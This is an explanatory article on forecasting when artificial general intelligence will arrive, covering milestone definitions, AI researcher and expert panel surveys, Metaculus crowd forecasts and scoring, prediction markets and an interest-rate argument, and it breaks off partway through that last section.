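# Predicting when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and why preparing for it is a different question

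## What AGI forecasts predict, and how to read one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most cognitive or economically valuable work at least as well as people do, though authors differ, sometimes widely, on the exact bar. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Forecasters build timelines from expert surveys, crowd predictions, trends in computing power and in what AI systems can do, and measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that expert forecasts had moved over five years from mid-century toward the near term.

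Predicting when AGI will arrive and deciding what to do before then are separate problems. Predicting the date requires evidence about the technology and a definition of AGI precise enough to check the prediction against later. Planning requires some of that evidence too, but also a view of which outcomes matter, which actions are available, what budgets and politics allow, and how much risk is tolerable. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still choose differently. They conclude that the policy question is how to prepare for a range of futures, with the date as one input among several. That conclusion holds better for some decisions than for others, and we can't tell which until we know what the date in a forecast refers to.

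### The milestones

The best-known surveys of AI researchers ask when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first of the series, defined HLMI as the point at which unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The surveys also ask about full automation of labor, the point at which people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore the parts of a job where being human is itself the qualification, as with jury service.

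In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the average dates by which respondents gave the two milestones a 50% chance were about 70 years apart. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the dates should have been close together. The wording of a question can evidently account for much of a forecast timeline.

Specialists also get these definitions wrong. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's instructions excluded. They also use an older, much easier definition of HLMI, from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom: machines that match a typical human in most professions. (Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and the authors checked it.) Machines may well meet that definition many years before they can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, which is also called HLMI.

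Transformative AI is a different sort of milestone because it is defined by its effects, so a highly capable system that nobody uses would not qualify. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the term in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Modelers often quantify this change, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

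The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, prefers narrower tests, two of which are based on what an AI company would give up. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as existing once an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) applies the same comparison to research. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would sooner rely wholly on automated researchers than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. This is a higher bar than coding because research also requires what the group calls research taste, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

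Top-expert-dominating AI equals or beats the best human specialists at nearly every kind of mental work. To meet the test in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a system placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It does not have to do all of those jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

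### Existence, deployment and effect

Even when forecasters agree on the milestone, they may be predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is deployed in widely used products and workflows; and when it starts to measurably change productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first, while economists mostly forecast the third. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), for example, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists, AI company employees and others what AI would do to the US economy.

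In an example from the RAND review, an AI researcher predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. These forecasts would both be correct if a laboratory finished a system in 2030 that does most paid cognitive work as well as people do, but national employment figures showed nothing unusual until the mid-2040s. That could happen if only the laboratory and a few customers ran the system for some years, and other firms then adopted it piecemeal while they settled questions of liability and rebuilt their procedures around it.

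A fifteen-year lag is plausible. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after manufacturers first adopted electricity. But a long lag isn't guaranteed, because ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a capable enough system might help deploy itself. The two forecasts are therefore compatible only if the lag is long, and anyone who expects deployment to take two years can't accept both.

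Which moment matters depends on the decision. A system that helps attackers break into computers is dangerous from the day it exists, possibly well before anyone would call it AGI, so security measures have to be ready when the capability appears. Labor and education policy can respond to economic effects, which come later and leave more time to watch and adjust.

### Reading a skewed forecast

A full forecast gives a probability for each date. In early 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord worked through one such forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of *AI 2027*, had forecast when top-expert-dominating AI would arrive. Adding up the figures Ord reports gives the following:

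| By | Chance that it has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2028 (the single likeliest year) | 27% |
| 2030 | 50% |
| January 2033 (end of the next US presidential term) | 63% |
| January 2037 (end of the term after that) | 76% |
| Some point after 2050 | 90% |

The mode is the most likely single year, here 2028, though Kokotajlo's numbers gave a 73% chance that 2028 would pass without the event. The median, 2030, is the date that the event is equally likely to come before or after. The 80% interval runs from the date by which the event is 10% likely to have happened to the date by which it is 90% likely, here from 2027 to sometime after 2050. The true date has a 20% chance of falling outside that interval.

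Forecasts of this kind are skewed toward later dates because the predicted event can't happen before the present, but there is no limit on how late it could happen. In the same AI Futures Project post of December 2025, Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland gave an even more skewed forecast for an Automated Coder: a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032, and 90% only by 2085. His median is five years after his 10% date but more than fifty years before his 90% date.

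The far end of such a curve is less reliable than the rest, because forecasters have little evidence about dates that distant and a change of a few percentage points moves the endpoint by years. In that post, Kokotajlo put about 6% on there being no AGI by 2050. That would put the 90% date before 2050, which does not fit the interval that Ord reports.

Kokotajlo's forecast, shortened to one number, is "four years", which Ord thinks almost everyone would hear as "between three and five years". According to the table, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of AGI arriving before the current presidential term ends in January 2029, about three years out, and a 50% chance of it arriving by the end of 2030, about five years out. So about 22% of the probability falls within that window. Someone who plans around it ignores the other 78%, including a 10% chance that AGI arrives within a year and a 10% chance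 that it takes more than 25 years, the two cases in which sensible plans would differ most.

Newspapers have made the same mistake. In January 2026, several reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland objected that they had compared the group's old modal year with different kinds of new figures. Some used a median, and others used the output of the group's model with every parameter set to its median value, which can differ from the median of the model's simulations. Kokotajlo's median did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030.

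Some disagreements about whether timelines are "short" or "long" also come down to this. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that ten to twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true under Ord's forecast for transformative AI, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

Kokotajlo no longer holds the forecast in the table. In April 2026 he moved his median earlier by about a year and a half, and in November Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, estimated a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

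### Compute and growth rates

One reason for the April revision was a new estimate of how quickly AI is becoming able to complete longer software tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of these tasks by the time a skilled person would need to do them. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of this length from 5.5 months to 4. This raises growth over a year from about 4.5-fold to eightfold, and shortens the time needed for tenfold growth from about 18 months to 13.

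Compute means computing resources, including chips and the processing they do. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations, so forecasters multiply training compute by the gain from algorithms and call the product effective compute. If a developer trains with four times as many operations as last year, and its algorithms need only a third as many operations for the same result, effective compute has grown twelvefold, a little more than one order of magnitude.

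### The claim that AGI is already here

All these forecasts put the milestone in the future. But *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026), a comment article, argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already count as AGI.

They start by rejecting some supposed requirements for general intelligence. A machine need not know everything or master every field, since no human does. It also need not work the way a brain does or outperform people. They argue that machines should be judged as people judge one another, by conversation and conduct, without looking inside anyone's head. Erika Johnson, writing for the authors' university, describes the three tiers of evidence they use. The lowest is adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level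 problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. They judged that frontier models had already met the lower two.

Philosophers objected to Chen and colleagues' argument in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence, because a large enough look-up table could in principle answer typed questions correctly without being intelligent. How a system produces its answers is therefore evidence too. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming and pursuing new goals. He thought Chen and colleagues gave too little support for their reply that an oracle which only answers questions would still be intelligent. Daniel Story argued that they change their standard. They begin with a system that can do almost every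 cognitive task a human can, but when critics raise tasks that involve a body, they call the demand anthropocentric.

Even if Maudlin is right, the forecasts would stand. Maudlin's objection concerns what intelligence is, while HLMI and top-expert-dominating AI are tests of what work a system can do, so a look-up table that could do 95% of remote jobs would pass. Story's point is a bigger problem for forecasters, because a date means little if what counts as AGI can change within one short article.

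The dispute resumed in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI had arrived. Neither offered a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago, but that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts avoided the need for a definition by estimating when more than half of their own panel would agree that AGI exists. Their median answer was 2050.

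Ord illustrates the vagueness of "AGI" by comparing it to a cloud around a mountain, with superintelligence as the clear air above. Hikers who see the cloud from a distance plan to rope themselves together inside it, where they won't be able to see far, and pack cameras for the view from above. Hours later they notice a faint haze. Visibility falls to ten metres, then nine, then eight, and nobody can say at which step they entered the cloud, though eventually all agree that they have come out on top. Similarly, the term "AGI" was precise enough for early preparation, but it is much less useful once the transition has begun.

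Ord thinks the threshold for AGI is already becoming unclear. He would set the bar higher than Chen and colleagues do but accepts that this is debatable, and it is harder to settle because current models are superb at some tasks and poor at others. He prefers to forecast when AI will change civilisation, for instance by making half of all people permanently unemployable or by doubling the rate of technological progress, because many plans need to pay off before then. The AI Futures Project has almost stopped using the term AGI and relies on its narrower tests instead. Either approach makes a forecast easier to check later, which is no longer possible for "AGI by 2030" unless the term is defined.

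## Surveys of AI researchers and other experts

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led four surveys of AI researchers on when machines will outperform people, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The newest published answers date from October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports them, came out in a journal in October 2025, so its figures are older than they look. That same month, Grace promised in *FAQ*, a defence of the surveys' method, that the 2024 results would come soon, but they had not appeared by mid-2026.

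### Who answered in 2023, and what they answered

Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) took part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting a disproportionate number of people with strong views on AI risk. Participants could earn $50, because a pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate substantially. The survey's 2022 round had contacted only NeurIPS and ICML researchers, of whom 738 (17%) took part.

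Each participant saw a random selection of the questions. The analysis of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) uses 1,714 answers, and the analysis of full automation of labor uses 774.

Half of the participants estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the "fixed-probabilities" wording). The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10 years, 20 years and, for HLMI, 40 years (the "fixed-years" wording). Both sets of answers are points on the same curve, so in principle the two wordings should produce the same forecast.

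To turn the points into a forecast, Grace and colleagues first fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers, using a family of curves that start at zero, rise, and flatten out with a long tail toward late dates. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually passes near the three points rather than exactly through them. They then averaged everyone's curves year by year. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 80%, 50% and 5%, the combined curve is at 45% in 2040. The headline date is the year in which the combined curve crosses 50%, which may not be a year that any of the three would have named.

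Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years. They also excluded answers from 206 people, about one in thirteen, whose probabilities fell for later years, because the chance that something will have happened by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later. In December 2024, AI Impacts published a reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, with open code that lets anyone try other ways of combining the 2023 answers.

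### Two questions, 69 years apart

The combined forecasts reached 50% in these years:

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two columns should nearly match. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why they differ, but point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". And participants answered the question about full automation of labor only after giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople, AI researchers and an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated.

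The order of the questions seems the more likely explanation. Someone who has just spent a minute picturing the hardest job to automate has a concrete reason to choose a late date, while reading the words "every task" doesn't lead anyone to look for the hardest one. The assumption about science excludes wars and collapses from the HLMI forecast, but researchers would have to expect a great many of them for this to explain the 69-year gap.

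The gap between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities wordings is harder to explain, because both refer to the same milestone. In 2023, participants given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years ahead, while those given fixed years put it 34 years ahead. The fixed-years wording had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. In a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then extrapolated from the answers to get a median of 19 years.

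So a single survey gives a date of 2040, 2042, 2047, 2057 or 2116 for something like human-level AI, depending on the question. Researchers evidently work out a date when asked, using whatever the question has just brought to mind, rather than reporting one they already had.

Surveying more people doesn't remove bias caused by a question's wording. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but if the wording leads everyone to give later dates, the average will be later too. Grace and colleagues point out that the 2023 curve has a narrower confidence band than the 2022 curve only because more people answered. Individual forecasts remained widely scattered.

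Answers to the two questions differ less at the early end of the curve. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation of labor a 10% chance by 2037, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years at the median. The answers are therefore fairly consistent on whether researchers take an early arrival seriously, but not on a central date.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

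The Forecasting Research Institute launched a newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. It surveys a smaller group much more often, and asks mostly about things that can later be measured. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported results from the first three waves that November in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They had recruited 339 experts, aiming for the kind of people policymakers would consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. The same questions go to about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mainly on geopolitics.

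Of the 277 experts who answered the second wave, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 came from industry. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these groups, few of them statistically significant.

For most quantities, panelists give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, and explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and gave a 75% chance that the figure would reach at least 9%. The median expert also expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030, about seven times its share at the time of the survey. These are large changes, but most panelists rejected the view of AI company leaders that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029.

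Forecasts varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the experts predicted that drugs discovered with AI would bring in more than half of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter predicted less than 10%. Across all questions that let panelists express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's uncertainty about their own answer, so about half would remain even if the experts all agreed.

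#### Votes and probabilities

Wording also caused trouble in the panel's first wave. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The average for the rapid scenario was 23%, and Murphy and colleagues at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a share of votes is not a probability.

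Suppose every panelist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest will choose something slower. The average answer is then 23%, even though every panelist is certain that the panel as a whole won't choose "rapid". The blogger titotal explained this problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its wording. A commenter on the post also objected that the baseline scenario already assumed more progress than several outside forecasts did, which could have affected how panelists interpreted the other two scenarios.

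#### The 2026 waves

In 2026 the institute has asked about robotics, the economy, security, catastrophic risks and, in the tenth wave, benefits such as longer lives. Its blog summaries are best checked against the full reports. After the fifth wave, in February, Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the summary made superforecasters sound more positive about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter.

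The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, is the most directly relevant to AGI and produced the median of 2050 mentioned earlier. Panelists forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and the question gave them a definition to apply. AGI must be a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary uses a different standard, the best human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

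The median date of 2050 assumes that the panel reaches this agreement before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the probabilities for each date by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039 (down from 25%), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds somewhere in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because each figure used is a median over different people's answers.

The panel's date for AGI is later than the 2047 date researchers gave for HLMI in the 2023 survey. This is odd, because HLMI also covers physical tasks and so should be harder to reach than the panel's version of AGI. The panel's requirement of a commercial product that a majority recognises may explain some of the difference. AI advanced a good deal between the two surveys, which should have made the panel's date earlier, so the rest of the difference presumably comes from who answered and how the question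 was worded.

### Knowing the field and forecasting it

AI researchers know the technology, but few practise forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that experts in other subjects have often forecast poorly. Only 7.6% of their participants reported having thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The questions also require judging how hard it is to automate surgery or shop work, and expertise in machine learning is little help with that. The survey took about 15 minutes, whereas LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each wave.

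Superforecasters have more practice at forecasting than the experts but don't give very different dates, so lack of practice is probably not the main problem. In 2025 they expected slightly less progress than the experts, and in the eighth wave they expected AGI slightly sooner, with a median of 2047. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that both groups had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, the superforecasters more so. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, reviewed forecasts from several kinds of expert in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and concluded that each group has its own weaknesses and that none of the forecasts is especially reliable.

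### Who takes part

The choice of respondents can matter a lot in a survey. Müller and Bostrom's early survey on human-level AI, conducted in 2012–13, received 170 responses. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) pointed out that 72 of the respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and that this group had been the most eager to reply. Only 29 came from a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI. People who choose to work on general intelligence are likely to think it more achievable than their colleagues do.

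Inviting every author at six large venues avoids most of that problem, but 85% of those invited in 2023 did not take part. Grace replies that this is normal for a survey of its size, and notes that a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%. Grace and colleagues also looked up details of people who had not responded. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI sooner than others did, so a representative sample would probably have produced a somewhat earlier date.

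Only a small share of participants had thought hard about timing, so enthusiasts or worriers are unlikely to have dominated the sample. But this also makes the forecast less reliable, because a survey can represent AI researchers very well and still consist mostly of first guesses.

### What repeated questions can show

Grace's best reply to the complaints about wording is that the questions have stayed almost identical since 2016. If a wording adds twenty years to everyone's answer, it should add about as much each time, so the change from one survey to the next should reflect a real change of mind. To keep the surveys comparable, Grace and colleagues have even kept a mistake from 2016, when the HLMI question offered 40 years as its last date and the other questions offered 50.

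Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 37 years away to 24, and the forecast for full automation of labor fell from 142 years away to 93. Each is a drop of about 35%, although the two questions produced very different dates. Both changes were statistically significant among participants given the fixed-probabilities wording. The new venues in the 2023 survey don't explain the changes, since NeurIPS and ICML authors gave much the same answers that year as the full sample.

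From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later. In 2023, the forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers had changed their minds much more about the distant, general milestones than about the concrete ones.

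Asking different people each time also leaves some doubt about who has changed their mind. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) went back in late 2019 to some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the shift to be statistically significant. If the shift was real, these researchers moved their forecasts further into the future shortly before a run of rapid progress, and so may have changed their minds in the wrong direction.

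LEAP can routinely track the same people over time. In its first and eighth waves, nine months apart, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individually, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier rating, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

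Nine months is much shorter than the six years between Grace's first two surveys, but it can still be a long time. In the eighth wave, panelists forecast the longest software task, by METR's measure, that any AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

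## Crowd forecasts and market signals

Survey answers are fixed once the survey closes, but on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, anyone can post a forecast, revise it when news arrives and build up a scored record. Two of its questions are about the arrival of AGI, and each has close to two thousand forecasters. Financial markets may also reflect expectations about AGI, though they weren't designed to forecast it and are harder to interpret.

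### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

For a date question, each forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible dates. Metaculus then publishes the median forecast as its Community Prediction, giving more weight to recent forecasts. Without the weighting, forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20% on a yes-or-no question would give a median of 60%. The median would stay at 60% if the lowest forecaster dropped to 1%, because it doesn't depend on how far the other forecasts are from the middle one. But if the middle forecaster withdrew, it would fall to 50% even though nobody had changed their mind.

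Forecasters on Metaculus compete for points and don't buy or sell anything, so it is not a prediction market. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, every score on the site derives from the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. This rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. On the site's Baseline scale, where answering 50% earns nothing, someone who believes an event is 80% likely and says so gains 68 points if it happens and loses 132 if it doesn't, an average gain of 28. Exaggerating to 90% would gain 85 points or lose 232, an average gain of about 21. A second scale, the Peer score, measures how far a forecaster's log score is above or below everyone else's.

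The scoring works less well for distant events. Metaculus averages each score from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and if the event happens early, the remaining time counts as zero. Without this rule, people could game a question such as "Will someone land on the Moon before 2030?" by starting near 100%, because only a "yes" can come early. But as of February 2025, the harder AGI question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), was scheduled to close in December 2199. If AGI arrived in late 2030, forecasters would have earned points for about 10 of the 179 years, and the best possible Baseline score of 183 would shrink to about 10. Honest forecasting would still be the best strategy, but the score would give people little reason to spend time on it.

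### What counts as AGI on Metaculus

People usually call the two questions "weak" and "strong". Our World in Data (2023) reproduced the weak question's criteria, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has most of the strong one's. *Forecasting AGI*, a blog post from early 2025, supplies the exact thresholds for the strong question's two written tests. A single system has to pass all four items in a column:

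| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge and language | 90% on a Winograd test, which involves working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on MMLU, an academic exam |
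| Mathematics or code | A 75th-percentile score on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | 90% of the APPS programming problems, at the first attempt |
| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after under 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, posted that only the Atari game remained on the weak list. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT. But the question requires a single system to pass all the tests. The SAT item also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which outsiders can't easily check for a commercial model. The question was still open that summer.

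One criterion on the strong list has probably been met. In *AI competence in diverse fields of expertise*, the Metaculus user isinlor (2020) asked separately when an AI would show this kind of competence on MMLU, and the site resolved the question to 20 June 2025.

Sarma and colleagues argue that crowd forecasts are probably too early, because a question with checkable criteria has to be narrower than most ideas of AGI, and narrower targets are easier to reach. This is convincing for the weak question, but forecasts on the strong question could be either too early or too late. 80,000 Hours considers the strong question too strict because it includes robotics, and too lenient because it leaves out long independent projects and original scientific insight. A system could therefore pass all four tests without being able to do most remote jobs, or do most remote jobs but leave the question open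 because it could not assemble the model Ferrari.

The last of the four items to be met sets the date, and it may be late for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Developers stop using old benchmarks once they have better ones, and *Forecasting AGI* found that most of the best models in early 2025 had no published result on either MMLU or APPS.

### Where the median has been

Sarma and colleagues put the crowd's median at about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* and a review of timelines by the research group Epoch AI fill in some of the years between, and Metaculus itself supplies the latest figures:

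| Forecast made | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | about 2070 |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| October 2022 | | 2039 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| About July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Nearly all of the strong forecast's well-known shift toward earlier dates happened before the middle of 2023. Since then the median has stayed between 2030 and 2033. It moved more than two years later by March 2026 and then almost two years earlier in about four months, so a change of a year or two is unremarkable. The spread is more informative. In the latest forecast, the middle half of the probability ran from March 2028 to October 2036, a range of more than eight years that is only a little narrower than in February 2025.

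In spring 2023, the crowd's median forecast on the weak question was that someone would announce a qualifying system by January 2026, and nobody did. The crowd gave this only a 50% chance, so one miss doesn't make it a bad forecast, and the earlier forecast of 2050 may well prove less accurate.

The crowd has also grown, from about 20 forecasters on the weak question at the start to 747 by spring 2023 and about 1,800 by summer 2026, so some of the movement may come from newcomers who already expected AGI sooner. 80,000 Hours suspects that the people who answer are unusually interested in AI. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a similar definition in 2022 and gave a median of 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The Metaculus median that October was 21 years earlier.

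### Why long bets make poor markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 50 cents implies a chance of about 50%. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, but that incentive mostly disappears when contracts take a long time to settle.

Suppose a contract costs 50 cents today and pays $1 in 14 years if AGI exists by then. A trader who puts the chance at 60% expects to make 20% in total, or about 1.3% a year. If a safe bond pays 4% a year, the same 50 cents would grow to 87 cents, so buying the contract makes financial sense only for someone who puts the chance above 87%. By the same arithmetic, betting against AGI makes sense only for someone who puts it below 13%. Anyone in between has no financial reason to trade, even if they think the price is wrong. A platform can reduce this problem by paying interest on the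 stakes.

Few people trade these contracts, so the price is easy to manipulate. Sarma and colleagues point out that some traders also hold stakes in AI companies and might gain more from a headline about short timelines than they would lose on the bet.

Wording matters as much in prediction markets as on Metaculus. *Forecasting AGI* compared the forecasts in early 2025. Manifold traders, using a loose definition that covered any intellectual task a human can do, gave AGI a 47% chance of arriving before 2028. Metaculus, whose definition included a robotics item, had a median of mid-2030. Polymarket and Kalshi gave 27% and 24% odds that OpenAI would *announce* AGI during 2025, which a company can do for publicity. A statement like Greg Brockman's in September 2026 could settle such a contract while people still disagree about whether AGI exists.

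### When the forecasters are machines

Metaculus also runs contests between people and AI forecasting bots. In the last quarter of 2024, 44 bots competed for $30,000, and ten professional forecasters answered 122 of the same questions as a benchmark. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but had been 20 points a year before that.

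Metaculus also has a question on when an AI will be better than people at forecasting on the site. At one point, the 183 forecasters who had answered put the date at September 2031.

A bot that beat every professional in such contests would still have proved itself only on questions that resolve within months. Those questions have recent precedents and a steady supply of relevant news, and forecasters who do badly find out soon enough to improve. Forecasters get no such practice at predicting when AGI will arrive. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the difficulty with a question about whether the common cold would become half as frequent by 2040. One AI forecaster answered 7% and another 8.8%. The two systems have probably read much the same material, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, and nobody can check before 2040.

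The record of human forecasts is also limited to questions that have already resolved. In 2023 Metaculus reviewed 64 such yes-or-no questions about AI. It used the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, for which lower is better and a constant answer of 50% gives 0.25. The Community Prediction scored 0.207, and it did better on questions about dates and quantities. The crowd therefore has some skill at forecasting AI, but Metaculus warned that a good record across these questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. Bots could help soonest with intermediate milestones, because it costs little to have them forecast hundreds of events that resolve within a year.

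### The interest-rate argument

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for a forecast in a far larger market. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), whose title refers to the efficient-market hypothesis, they argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates would be high. (A real rate is what remains after subtracting expected inflation.) People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. The standard formula is

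r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate and g is the expected yearly growth of consumption. ρ measures impatience, the extra return people want merely for waiting. σ measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people get richer; when σ = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of one more dollar.

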